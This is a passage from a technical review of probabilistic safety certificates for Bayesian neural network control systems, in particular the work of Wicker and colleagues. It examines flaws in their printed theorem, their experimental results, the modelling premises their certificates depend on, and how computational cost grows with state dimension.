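These inequalities do not compare the true probabilities of the two policies, so the max-cert policy can succeed less often than a policy with a smaller certified bound. For example, the point mass might succeed with probability 0.95 on a short route close to the obstacle, but the verifier may prove only 0.60 if many landing boxes on this route overlap the obstacle. A wide detour runs out of time more often and succeeds with probability 0.85, but the verifier can prove 0.80. The max-cert policy takes the detour, which raises the guarantee by 0.20 and lowers the true probability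 by 0.10.

A high bound limits this loss, because no policy can succeed with probability above 1. A policy with a certified value of 0.97 is therefore within 0.03 of the best possible. If the certified value is only 0.2, another policy could be much better.

### Problems in the printed theorem

If the recursion is monotone, a better action at a later time never lowers an earlier value, so choosing the best action separately in each cell gives the largest bound overall. Wicker and colleagues state this as a theorem for the variant that groups landing cells into bands with values between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$.

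The printed formula multiplies the probability of each band by its upper end, $v_i$, but a sound bound needs the lower end, $v_{i-1}$. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.9 and 1, and every network leads from some cell to states from which the goal is unreachable. Those states have value 0 and belong to the lowest band. The printed formula would give the cell a value of 0.9 before the noise factor, while using the lower end would give 0. Wicker and colleagues printed the same formula in 2021 and kept it in the final journal version in 2024.

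The bands cause another problem. A network counts toward a band only if all its landing cells have values in that band. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and a network leads to two cells that both have value 0.6. The network then counts with a weight of 0.5. If a better action raises one of the cells to 0.9, the two cells are in different bands and the network no longer counts. A better action at a later time has then lowered an earlier value, so the theorem can fail even with the correct weights. To fix this, one can drop the upper limit of each band and give each network the highest level that all its landing cells reach.

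### Testing a hundred forces in every cell

Neither problem affects the scoring procedure that Wicker and colleagues use to build a table of actions. For the point mass, 100 candidate forces are spaced evenly over the square of allowed values. For each candidate, the procedure draws 250 networks from the posterior, computes a landing box for each network and finds the lowest certified value in that box. The candidate's score is the average of these 250 values.

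Suppose that with one force, 200 networks have a lowest value of 0.9 and the other 50 touch the obstacle, so the score is 0.72. With another force, all 250 networks have a lowest value of 0.75. The second force is chosen, although the single-threshold algorithm with $v_1 = 0.9$ would have given it a value of 0.

If the posterior is a list of more than 250 networks, the score is only an estimate, and picking the highest of 100 estimates favours those that are high by chance. The verifier can get a sound bound by certifying the chosen force afterwards with the whole list.

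If every candidate scores 0, the printed procedure returns a force of zero and the mass coasts. This could be a poor choice in a cell where the bound is 0 only because the enclosures are loose. A sensible alternative would be to keep an earlier policy's action there.

### Training a network for each time step

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of action components: with ten values per component, two components give 100 candidates and three give 1,000. Wicker and colleagues therefore also describe a policy made of small neural networks, one for each time step. Their networks have 36 hidden neurons, and training for each time step starts from the network trained for the next time step.

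Training needs a gradient, but certified values are constant within each cell and jump at its edges, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The loss uses distances instead. Let $A_k$ be the set of states whose next-step certified value is at least a threshold $p_t$, and $R_k$ the set of states whose value is at most $1 - p_t$. With $\bar f$ for the average prediction of the sampled networks and $d$ for the distance from a point to a set, the loss is

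$$\alpha\, d(\bar f, A_k) - (1-\alpha)\, d(\bar f, R_k).$$

Wicker and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.25$, so moving away from bad states counts three times as much as approaching good ones. (Their text treats the formula as a loss to minimise, but the printed version has the opposite signs. It also sums the predictions instead of averaging them.) The full training method minimises the worst loss over a small neighbourhood of each starting state. Bound propagation gives an upper bound on this worst loss that has a usable gradient.

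A low loss does not guarantee a high certified value. If half of the networks predict a landing point just left of a small goal and the other half just right of it, the average prediction lies in the goal even though every network's prediction misses. $R_k$ can also contain good states whose certified value is 0 only because the bounds are loose, and training then steers the system away from them. These weaknesses can lower the certified value but cannot make it unsound, provided the verifier runs the ordinary recursion on the trained networks.

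In 2021, Wicker and colleagues trained a policy by gradient descent on a reward combined with the lower bound. The ends of the landing boxes are differentiable, but the value computed from them changes in jumps, although Wicker and colleagues describe the bound as differentiable.

### Three obstacle courses

The main 2023 experiments use the table of actions for the point mass. In the first course, V1, one obstacle lies between the start and the goal. V2 adds two more obstacles that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaved triangles.

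For each course, Wicker and colleagues first learned a model and a policy together. The policy began as a random action in each cell. They repeatedly ran it, retrained the model on the new data and adjusted the actions by gradient descent. The reward was higher for moving toward the goal and lower for coming close to an obstacle. For V1, this took 15 rounds of 20 runs, each up to 25 steps. The model was a Bayesian neural network with 50 hidden neurons, and they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to obtain its posterior. They then certified the learned policy over 50 steps, computed a max-cert policy for the same model and compared the two.

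In the table below, coverage is the share of cells with a bound above 0. Dividing the average bound by the coverage gives the average bound over those cells alone.

| Course | Policy | Average bound | Coverage | Average where positive | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Learned | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 | 0.789 |
| V1 | Max-cert | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| V2 | Learned | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 | 0.805 |
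| V2 | Max-cert | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 | 0.815 |
| Zigzag | Max-cert | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Coverage makes the method look better than it is because a bound of 0.01 counts as much as a bound of 0.99. The learned policy for V1 has more than three times the coverage of the one for Zigzag, but their average bounds are almost the same. A user who needs a success probability of 0.9 might find the Zigzag certificate more useful, because it covers few cells but gives them high bounds.

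The average bound rose by a factor of 3.7 on V1, 3.1 on V2 and 3.8 on Zigzag. The factor of eight to nine given in the paper's introduction does not match these results. On V2, most of the gain came from higher values in cells that already had a positive bound, while on Zigzag it came from cells that had none before, as coverage rose from 0.193 to 0.910.

Some increase in the bound is expected, since the max-cert policy optimises it and the learned policy does not. The rise in simulated success is more informative because the procedure does not optimise it directly. Wicker and colleagues attribute this rise to the difference in objectives. The reward only subtracts a finite penalty near obstacles, so a policy can accept some risk to make faster progress, whereas the recursion treats every collision as a complete failure. The experiments don't include a policy trained to maximise estimated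 success on the same model, so they don't show how much of the improvement requires certified values.

Even with the max-cert policy, 38% of the cells in V2 have a bound of 0. Success may be impossible from some of these cells, such as those where the mass is already moving too fast toward a nearby obstacle. The average bound counts every cell equally, so even a perfect method could score below 1. The average bounds are also not directly comparable with the simulated success rates.

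### Bound and simulation from the same states

The 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues makes a fairer comparison by averaging the bounds over the cells where the simulated runs start. It covers three systems. The point mass and a hovercraft must reach a goal region, and the hovercraft must also stay within altitude limits. A simple car must drive through a zigzag course. Each simulated estimate uses 100 runs of the Bayesian model.

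| System | Simulated, before redesign | Bound, before | Simulated, after redesign | Bound, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, zigzag | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

The original policy for the point mass sometimes pushed too weakly in one direction and missed the goal. The redesign corrected this, raising both the success rate and the bound. The hovercraft already succeeded in every simulated run before the redesign, so the 0.30 gain in its bound came almost entirely from behaviour that is easier to certify.

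For the hovercraft, 100 successful runs are still compatible with a true success probability of 0.97, so they can't show whether the final bound of 0.971 is loose at all. They do show that the original bound of 0.668 was far too low, and that the car's bound of 0.855 probably still is. (The figure of 0.738 is not a possible share of 100 runs, nor is 0.789 a possible share of the 500 runs reported for 2023, so these numbers may average several batches.)

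All the starting states in this comparison are close to the goal, so losses have few steps over which to multiply. The small gaps after redesign are therefore weak evidence about states further away.

### Averages above the noise limit

Some of these bounds are higher than the published formula allows. Because of the noise cutoff, no cell outside the goal can have a certified value above $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$ in a system with four state variables. Yet the max-cert policy for V1 averages about 0.98 over its cells with positive bounds. Goal cells, which have a value of 1, could raise the average this far only if they made up at least 40% of those cells. The hovercraft's average of 0.971 is also above the limit.

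The printed scoring procedure omits the noise factor, and the runs may have omitted it too. This doesn't affect which action is chosen, because the factor is the same for every candidate. But including it would lower the guarantee, for example by about a third for a cell ten steps from the goal.

A wider cutoff would avoid most of this loss. If each noise value stays within the cutoff with probability 0.9999, the loss from the factor is about 0.04% per step, or 2% over 50 steps. The cutoff then grows from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, which makes the landing boxes larger. If the noise is small compared with the cells, corrected bounds could be close to the published ones.

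### Deeper models

In the depth experiment described earlier, the average bound fell from 0.811 with one hidden layer to 0.621 with three, then rose to 0.867 when Wicker and colleagues used more posterior samples for the three-layer model. They trained each model and its policy separately, but the models fitted the data about equally well and the policies looked similar. With the extra samples, the bound rose from 0 to above 0.6 in many cells.

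Wicker and colleagues conclude that bounds become more conservative with depth. This agrees with earlier work on single predictions, in which each layer adds some error to the enclosure. But they gave the extra samples only to the three-layer model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of too few samples.

These averages cover only half of the state space in V1. They are for learned policies, yet the one-layer average of 0.811 is higher than the 0.789 that the max-cert policy achieved over all of V1 with a wider network. An average bound is meaningful only with the model and the set of cells used to compute it.

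### No independent comparison so far

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a direct comparison of the full method with another, partly because related methods solve different problems. The interval method of Adams and colleagues uses fixed weights. A 2021 method by Lechner and colleagues handles Bayesian policies, but according to Wicker and colleagues it requires a known, noise-free model and covers only safety.

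The later paper *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports bounds up to 40% tighter than the previous best on standard image-classification benchmarks. This result concerns single predictions, so the gain over a trajectory is unknown. A small improvement at each step could multiply over a long horizon, but only if the one-step bound is the main source of looseness.

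*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) also uses bounds for design, but with forward reachable sets. Its tool, DiffReach, combines CROWN-style bounds on the networks with Taylor models of the motion. The reachable sets are differentiable, so training can adjust both a learned model and its controller to improve the sets. This avoids the jumps in a grid of certified values, but it gives a set of possible states rather than a success probability.

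## What a certificate says about the real system

Suppose that a starting cell has a certified value of 0.9, so the model provably succeeds from there with at least that probability. The claim that the real system succeeds at least 90% of the time needs five further premises:

1. The model matches the real system.
2. The posterior gives each candidate network the right probability.
3. The noise has the assumed distribution.
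4. Drawing new weights at every step describes the uncertainty correctly.
5. The computer's arithmetic is exact.

The recursion tests none of these, so a high certified value is no evidence for them.

### A proof about the model

Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their bounds are "valid only for a specifically trained BNN". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) likewise proposes proving AI systems safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.

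The model can be badly wrong about the real system. In one experiment on the point mass, Wicker and colleagues varied the number of training passes over the data. After 10 passes, the model's ten-step predictions were far from the true motion, and after 50 the accumulated error was still considerable. The predictions approached the true motion only with 250 passes or more. A certificate for the 10-pass model would be as mathematically valid as one for the final model. The poorly trained models also had lower certified values in this experiment, but the method does not guarantee this.

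Suppose the model's probability of moving from any state into any set of next states differs from the real probability by at most $\delta$. Each step then adds at most $\delta$ to the error, so the reach-avoid probabilities over $N$ steps differ by at most $N\delta$. For a certified value of 0.9 to guarantee a real success probability of at least 0.8 over 50 steps, $\delta$ must be at most 0.002.

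This measure is useless for the point mass, whose real equations contain no noise. Its next state is a single point, and a model with Gaussian noise gives any single point probability zero, so $\delta = 1$. The landing boxes offer a better test. If a cell has a positive certified value, the single-threshold algorithm has accepted at least one weight box there, and every cell in that box's landing box has a positive value at the next step. If the real next state always lies in an accepted landing box, the real system moves only through cells with positive values and reaches the goal every time, even if its certified value was only 0.3.

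For systems that steer by camera, the model must also supply the images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that this model is faithful. Earlier image generators took random inputs with no physical meaning, so a proof for a box of inputs did not show which conditions it covered. In their generator, each of these inputs represents a physical quantity, such as lighting, so a box of inputs is a stated range of conditions. Their generator also reproduced unseen camera images more accurately than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

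Akinwande and colleagues used the older generator to settle every cell of the braking-car benchmark described earlier, and the new one to settle over 80% of the cells in a version with colour images. These results apply only to generated images. Even if generated images match real ones well on average, a rare real image could still make the controller fail.

Another response is to keep testing the premise while the system runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether observed trajectories still support a learned safety certificate. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long it runs. That limit does not cover missed alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate is correct.

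### An overconfident posterior

A Bayesian certificate also depends on how the designers approximated the posterior. On the V1 obstacle course, Wicker and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights.

| Policy | Inference method | Average bound | Coverage | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Variational inference | 0.399 | 0.696 | 0.832 |
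| Learned | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.789 |
| Max-cert | Variational inference | 0.762 | 0.851 | 1.00 |
| Max-cert | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.94 |

For the learned policies, variational inference gave almost twice the average bound and 5 to 10 times less model uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues point out that it tends to underestimate uncertainty, so the higher bound may reflect overconfidence.

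This effect can be strong. Suppose that the next state is safe if it lies within distance 1 of the prediction, and that the correct predictive variance is 1. The verifier correctly calculates a probability of safety of 0.68 for a posterior with that variance, 0.975 for one with a fifth of it, and 0.998 for one with a tenth.

But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The variational policy also succeeded slightly more often in simulation, so part of its higher bound may come from better performance. With max-cert policies, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the higher average bound despite its greater uncertainty. The "variational" posterior also came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent passes through and uses no prior. The result may therefore not carry over to other forms of variational inference.

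Designers can check a posterior against data kept out of training. If the model predicts that the next state lies in some region with probability 0.9, about 90% of the held-out transitions should land in their predicted regions. The data must come from states the certified policy will visit, because a posterior can be accurate on average but overconfident near an obstacle.

### Noise with the wrong shape

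The recursion for Bayesian networks assumes zero-mean Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, drawn independently at each step. Its noise cutoff relies on the Gaussian shape. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the noise stays within the cutoff with probability at least 0.85, compared with 0.99 for Gaussian noise. With one state variable and ten steps, this lowers the noise factor from 0.90 to about 0.20.

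A verifier can use samples of the real disturbance instead of assuming its shape. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses finitely many samples to limit how much a barrier function can grow in one step. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence because the samples could be unrepresentative. If the limit holds at each step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it holds for $k$ steps in a row with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^k$. For a probability of at least 0.9 over 50 steps, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.002. If the condition is chosen before sampling, about 1,400 samples without a violation would establish this at 95% confidence.

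The product $(1-\epsilon)^k$ relies on independence between steps. *LUCID* (2025), a method for certifying black-box systems, also assumes independent noise from a single distribution. A steady side wind violates this assumption because it pushes in the same direction at every step. An error in a learned model can also persist from step to step.

### A fixed drift and a redrawn one

Suppose an object starts at 0 and moves at each step by an unknown drift, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It is safe if it stays within distance 1 of the start for two steps.

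If each step draws a new drift, the object is at 1 or −1 after the first step, and both positions are safe. The second step returns it to 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves it to distance 2, which is unsafe. The probability of safety is therefore 0.5, exactly the value the backward recursion gives.

If the drift is unknown but fixed, the object moves the same way twice and always ends at distance 2. The probability of safety is then 0, so the certificate of 0.5 is not a lower bound.

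The gap grows with the horizon. After 100 steps, an object with a fixed drift is 100 units away, while redrawn drifts typically leave it about 10 units away. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, studied a system that also pulls the state back toward zero:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + \text{noise}.$$

In 20,000 simulated trajectories, redrawing the unknown offset $\theta$ at each step gave a much smaller spread than keeping it fixed. If $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 1 and we ignore the noise, the long-run standard deviation of the state is 20 with a fixed offset and 3.2 with a redrawn one. The probability that the state lies between −10 and 10 at a late time step is then 0.38 if the offset is fixed and 0.998 if it is redrawn.

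Shorter time steps make the error worse. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, analysed a similar system in continuous time, with a pull toward zero of strength $a$ and an unknown constant push. If a prediction method takes Euler steps of length $h$ and treats the push as independent of the current state, its long-run variance is too small by a factor of

$$\frac{ah}{2 - ah}.$$

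For $ah = 0.1$ the predicted variance is 1/19 of the correct value, and for $ah = 0.01$ it is 1/199. A designer could therefore raise a certificate by choosing a shorter time step, without learning anything new about the system.

Redrawing the weights at every step can also make a certificate too low. Suppose that 1% of the networks predict an immediate crash from every state, while the others predict 50 safe steps followed by arrival at the goal. The probability of success is 0.99 if the weights stay fixed, but it falls to $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ if they are redrawn, because each step then carries a new 1% risk of a crash. The redrawn value is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the fixed one.

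Redrawing the network from the posterior at each step is right for conditions that change from step to step, such as short gusts of wind. It also introduces little error when data are plentiful and the networks in the posterior nearly agree. But the point mass in Wicker and colleagues' experiments obeys the same equations throughout, and the spread of the posterior reflects uncertainty about those equations. The certificates therefore do not bound the probability that one fixed but unknown system succeeds.

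### Guarantees that keep the unknown fixed

Set-based methods don't have this problem. If a proof allows the unknown quantity to take any value in a set at every step, it also covers the case in which the value never changes. The verifier for the image generator described above relies on this fact when it lets the physical inputs vary from step to step, even though they stay constant within each training run.

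Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply the idea to Bayesian policies. They assume known equations of motion without noise and choose a weight box around the policy's average weights. They then look for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves for any weights in the box. They train a second, ordinary network to describe this set and retrain it whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. Once the check succeeds, the system stays safe forever, whether the policy redraws its weights from the box or keeps them.

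The proof covers only weights inside the box, so the policy must reject any others. The three test systems were an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task with three state variables. The largest certified boxes extended 2 standard deviations from the mean when the first layer was ordinary, and between 0.5 and 1.5 when every layer had random weights.

Designers can reject some of a policy's weights because they decide which policy runs. If the Bayesian network instead models the motion, they have no such choice, since the physics is fixed. The real system may correspond to weights outside the box, so the certificate must include the probability of those weights as possible failure.

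When the posterior is a stored list of networks, a verifier could adapt the backward recursion to fixed weights by running it separately for each network, with the same policy, and averaging the values at time 0. In the drift example, each drift gets a value of 0, so the average is correctly 0. In the example with a 1% crash risk, the average is 0.99 if the bounds for each network are tight. This takes about as many propagations as checking every network at every step, but the verifier must store a separate grid of values for each network.

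Choosing the actions becomes harder because the best action in a cell can depend on which network is correct. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) note in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* that finding the best worst-case performance that a policy without memory can achieve is NP-hard, even with only two fully known environments.

They also replace the single probability with two numbers, a performance level and a limit on the risk that a new environment falls below it. In one of their examples, a drone flies in weather that fixes the transition probabilities for the whole flight. The guarantee might be that the drone succeeds with probability at least 0.9 in at least 95% of environments. An average success probability of 0.9 would not distinguish a drone that fails one flight in ten in all weather from one that always fails in one type of weather out of ten.

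In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) draw many candidate dynamics functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. With enough draws, at least one candidate is close to the true dynamics with high probability. They simulate a trajectory from each candidate, keeping that function fixed over the whole horizon, and surround the trajectory with a tube that covers the remaining model error and bounded noise. Together, the tubes contain the true trajectory with high probability. Worst-case propagation one step at a time gives looser bounds because it ignores that the unknown function is the same at every step.

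The number of draws needed for an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log\bigl(1 - e^{-(C + \phi(\epsilon))}\bigr)}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the data and $\phi(\epsilon)$ grows as the tolerance shrinks. For $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 550 draws if $C + \phi(\epsilon) = 5$ and about 81,000 if it is 10. The method requires a known upper bound on a norm that measures how irregular the true function is, instead of requiring the true dynamics to follow the Gaussian process's distribution.

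Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, treat the system's energy function as fixed but unknown. They build one set of plausible values for the energy and another for the resulting motion, then design a controller that keeps the system safe for everything in both sets. If each set misses the truth with probability at most 0.05, the system is safe with probability at least 0.9. That probability does not shrink as the horizon grows, because the unknown function is drawn only once. They tested the controller on a mass on a spring.

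### Rounding and estimated integrals

Rounding errors can produce false proofs in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that violated properties a complete verifier had reported as proved. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a small example. A network with two tiny weights outputs $wx$ and $-wx$ and chooses the larger. Near $x = 0$, the slightest change of input can alter its decision. An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues rounded its upper bound on the network's sensitivity down to 0, which would mean that no change of input could alter the decision. The new, formally verified certifier gives a positive bound of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$.

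The order of operations matters too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that in double precision, rounding toward minus infinity, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The deployed network may add numbers in a different order from the verifier, or use lower precision, so a proof about one program may not hold for the other.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It also needs a margin for rounding in the deployed network. For small controllers in double precision, both corrections are usually tiny compared with the width of a cell, so this premise is much easier to fix than the others. Akinwande and colleagues recheck apparent failures in higher precision, which can catch false alarms but not false proofs of safety, the more dangerous error.

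The integral over the accepted weights can introduce a larger error if the posterior is neither an independent Gaussian nor a stored list of networks. For such posteriors, Wicker and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo or numerical integration, which gives an estimate instead of a bound. If 900 of 1,000 weight vectors sampled from the posterior lie in the accepted set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.86 on the set's probability, at 95% confidence. If a million such bounds for different cells and time steps must all hold together with 95% confidence, the lower bound falls to 0.81.

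## How cost and looseness grow with the state dimension

Even with an accurate model, the recursion works only for systems with few state variables. Each extra variable multiplies the number of cells and usually lowers the certified values.

### Counting the cells

Suppose the verifier divides the range of each of the $n$ state variables into $m$ intervals. The grid then has $m^n$ cells. The recursion needs a one-step bound for every cell at each of the $N$ time steps, or $N m^n$ bounds in total. To choose actions, the verifier also tries $t$ values for each of $c$ action variables, which raises the total to $t^c N m^n$. The number of bounds therefore grows linearly with the horizon $N$ and exponentially with $n$ and $c$.

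In 2023, Wicker and colleagues needed about six hours on 90 logical processor cores to certify the point mass over 50 steps. For the V1 course, their policy table has 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 = 30,625 cells. If they used the same grid for certification, they computed about 1.5 million one-step bounds over the 50 steps, at about 1.3 core-seconds each.

That figure is rough because the published settings are not quite consistent. The policy table for Zigzag has only 5,625 cells, yet the running times were about the same for all three courses. Covering velocities from −0.5 to 0.1 with cells of width 0.08 would take eight intervals instead of five.

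The point mass can also move in more than two dimensions, and each extra dimension adds one position and one velocity to the state. With 35 intervals for the position and 5 for the velocity, this multiplies the number of cells by 175. The figures in the table hold only if the time per bound stays the same.

| State variables | Cells | Time for 50 steps on the same 90 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30,625 | 6 hours |
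| 6 | 5.4 million | 44 days |
| 8 | 938 million | 21 years |
| 10 | 160 billion | 3,700 years |
| 12 | 29 trillion | 640,000 years |

A computer 175 times as fast would therefore allow only two more state variables. With twelve variables, storing the values for one time step would take 115 terabytes at four bytes per cell. A coarser grid with five intervals per variable would still take more than five years to compute. Three intervals per variable would take about four days, but each cell would cover a third of every variable's range, which is too coarse for most obstacle courses.

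The number of candidate actions also grows. With ten values per force component, six components would give a million candidates. According to the formula, choosing among the point mass's 100 candidates should take 100 times as long as certifying a given policy. But Wicker and colleagues report eight hours for choosing actions and six for certification, so the two programs must differ in other ways, perhaps in how many sampled networks they check.

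Interval models need a probability range for every pair of cells, so their size can grow with the square of the number of cells. With 30,625 cells, there are 938 million pairs for each action. Most of these pairs have almost no probability, and a verifier can safely count that probability as failure instead of storing it. But if the next state can land in five intervals along each of $n$ variables, every cell still has $5^n$ landing cells, or 625 for four variables and 244 million for twelve. Adams and colleagues also evaluate the linear bounds at all $2^n$ corners of each cell, which is 32 corners in their five-variable test and would be 4,096 with twelve variables. Their adaptive refinement uses fewer cells where the bounds are already good, but the computation still grows exponentially with $n$.

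### A ceiling from the noise cutoff

In the algorithm for Bayesian networks, the noise in each variable stays within the cutoff with probability $\eta$, so each step multiplies the certified value by $\eta^n$:

$$K_k(q) \;\le\; \eta^n \max_{q'} K_{k+1}(q'),$$

where the maximum runs over all cells that the landing boxes touch. Suppose that no chain of landing boxes leads from $q$ to the goal in fewer than $j$ steps. Goal cells have the value 1, so applying the inequality $j$ times gives

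$$K_k(q) \le \eta^{nj}.$$

With $\eta = 0.99$, the value used by Wicker and colleagues, the highest possible certified values are:

| State variables | 1 step from the goal | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

These limits apply even if the cells are tiny and the enclosures are exact. With twelve variables and ten steps, a system that always succeeds would get a certified value of at most 0.30.

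Raising $\eta$ raises the ceiling on certified values. A ceiling of at least 0.9 requires $\eta$ to be at least $0.9^{1/(nj)}$. The cutoff is 2.58 standard deviations for $\eta = 0.99$. Four variables and ten steps require $\eta = 0.9974$, or a cutoff of 3.0 standard deviations, and twelve variables and 50 steps require $\eta = 0.9998$, or 3.75 standard deviations. The cutoff needed to maintain the ceiling therefore grows slowly, even though the ceiling falls quickly when $\eta$ is fixed.

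A higher $\eta$ requires a wider cutoff, which makes every landing box larger. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, moving the cutoff from 2.58 to 3.75 standard deviations widens the box by 0.023 along each variable, slightly more than one position cell of the point mass. With twelve variables, a box that grows from three cells to four along each variable covers 17 million cells instead of 530,000, and the recursion uses the lowest value among them. If the noise is ten times smaller, the extra width is only about a tenth of a cell, so a higher $\eta$ has little downside.

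A verifier can also use more than one cutoff, because the general recursion allows several events as long as they don't overlap. One event can be noise below a narrow cutoff, and another can be noise between that cutoff and a wider one. Suppose there are twelve variables and every network passes the check. The lowest next-step value is 0.9 with the narrow cutoff ($\eta = 0.99$) and 0.6 with the wide one ($\eta = 0.9998$). The narrow cutoff alone gives $0.886 \times 0.9 = 0.80$, and the wide one alone gives $0.998 \times 0.6 = 0.60$. Using both gives $0.80 + (0.998 - 0.886) \times 0.6 = 0.86$. This requires no further propagation through the network because only the noise box changes.

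The noise ceiling is therefore a weakness of the published algorithm rather than an unavoidable effect of dimension, and the interval models of Adams and colleagues don't have it.

### Looser bounds on an equally fine grid

Certified values can fall with dimension even when each variable keeps the same number of intervals. Gracia and Lahijanian tested this on a building whose temperatures must stay within a safe range for 15 time steps. The controller was fixed, and the state contained one temperature per room. Every grid had 12 intervals per room. The noise had four intervals per room, so the number of noise pieces also grew exponentially. (The extra cell and the extra noise piece in each row of the table cover everything outside the grid.)

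| Rooms | Cells | Noise pieces | Average bound, intervals | Average bound, landing sets | Memory, intervals (GB) | Memory, landing sets (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 17 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 65 | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 257 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 0.200 | 0.544 |

The simulated success rate was 1.000 in every case, so almost all of the decline comes from looseness. The decline is much smaller with landing sets than with intervals, but adding the fourth room multiplied the memory use of landing sets by about 136. If memory kept growing at that rate, six rooms would need about 10 terabytes.

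The bounds loosen as the state dimension $n$ grows, partly because a landing box no larger than a cell usually crosses a grid line along each variable and so overlaps up to $2^n$ cells. The recursion then uses the worst of up to 16 cells with four variables and up to 4,096 with twelve.

Cells near the edge of the safe set also become more common. With ten intervals per variable, 59% of the cells in a four-variable grid touch the outer boundary, compared with 93% in a twelve-variable grid. From a cell at the boundary, even a slightly loose landing box can extend outside the safe set, where the value is 0.

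The wrapping effect can also get worse with dimension. If a step preserves all distances but makes each new variable a sum of all the old ones, with weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt n$, the interval rule $r' = |W|\,r$ gives a landing box whose sides are $\sqrt n$ times as long as the cell's. With 16 variables, the sides are four times as long, so the verifier would have to cut every cell into four along each variable to get back to the original width. This makes $4^{16}$, or about four billion, pieces per cell.

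A lower certified value doesn't always mean a looser bound, because the task itself can become harder. If each of twelve variables stays within its limits with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all twelve do so with probability 0.89.

### What the high-dimensional tests proved

According to the appendix of their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues tested a 25-dimensional car only for one-step forward invariance, which here means that the action doesn't move the car away from the goal region at the next step. They explain that certifying that the car reaches a goal over many steps would have required too many cells. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists the car among the systems with reach-avoid certificates, and its abstract mentions "problems of more than 10 dimensions".

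The appendix also lists 23 state variables and two controls for the car, so the figure of 25 probably counts both. A ball-shaped robot with eight state variables did get a certificate for reaching a goal, but the grid covered only some of those variables. The hovercraft seems to be the largest system in the paper with a complete grid. The settings list five state variables for it, but its equations contain four.

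A one-step test is much easier because the verifier can check any cell independently of the others. It doesn't need certified values for the states where the system might land, so it doesn't have to cover the whole state space.

The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues extends the point mass to more dimensions and again checks only one step at a time. A nearby goal moves ahead of the mass to guide it toward the final goal, so the verifier considers only the cells that the mass can reach in one step. In 48 dimensions the lower bound was still about 0.5. Tests of the twelve-dimensional version included networks with up to 1,000 hidden neurons, and training the policy with the recursion's loss greatly improved the bound.

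The noise cutoff may account for much of the loss in 48 dimensions. With 48 state variables, the noise factor limits a one-step bound to $0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$. The paper's dimension count for these systems includes forces as well as positions and velocities, so the 48 may consist of 32 state variables and 16 forces, which would raise the limit to 0.72. If the runs included the noise factor, a higher $\eta$ might have improved the result considerably.

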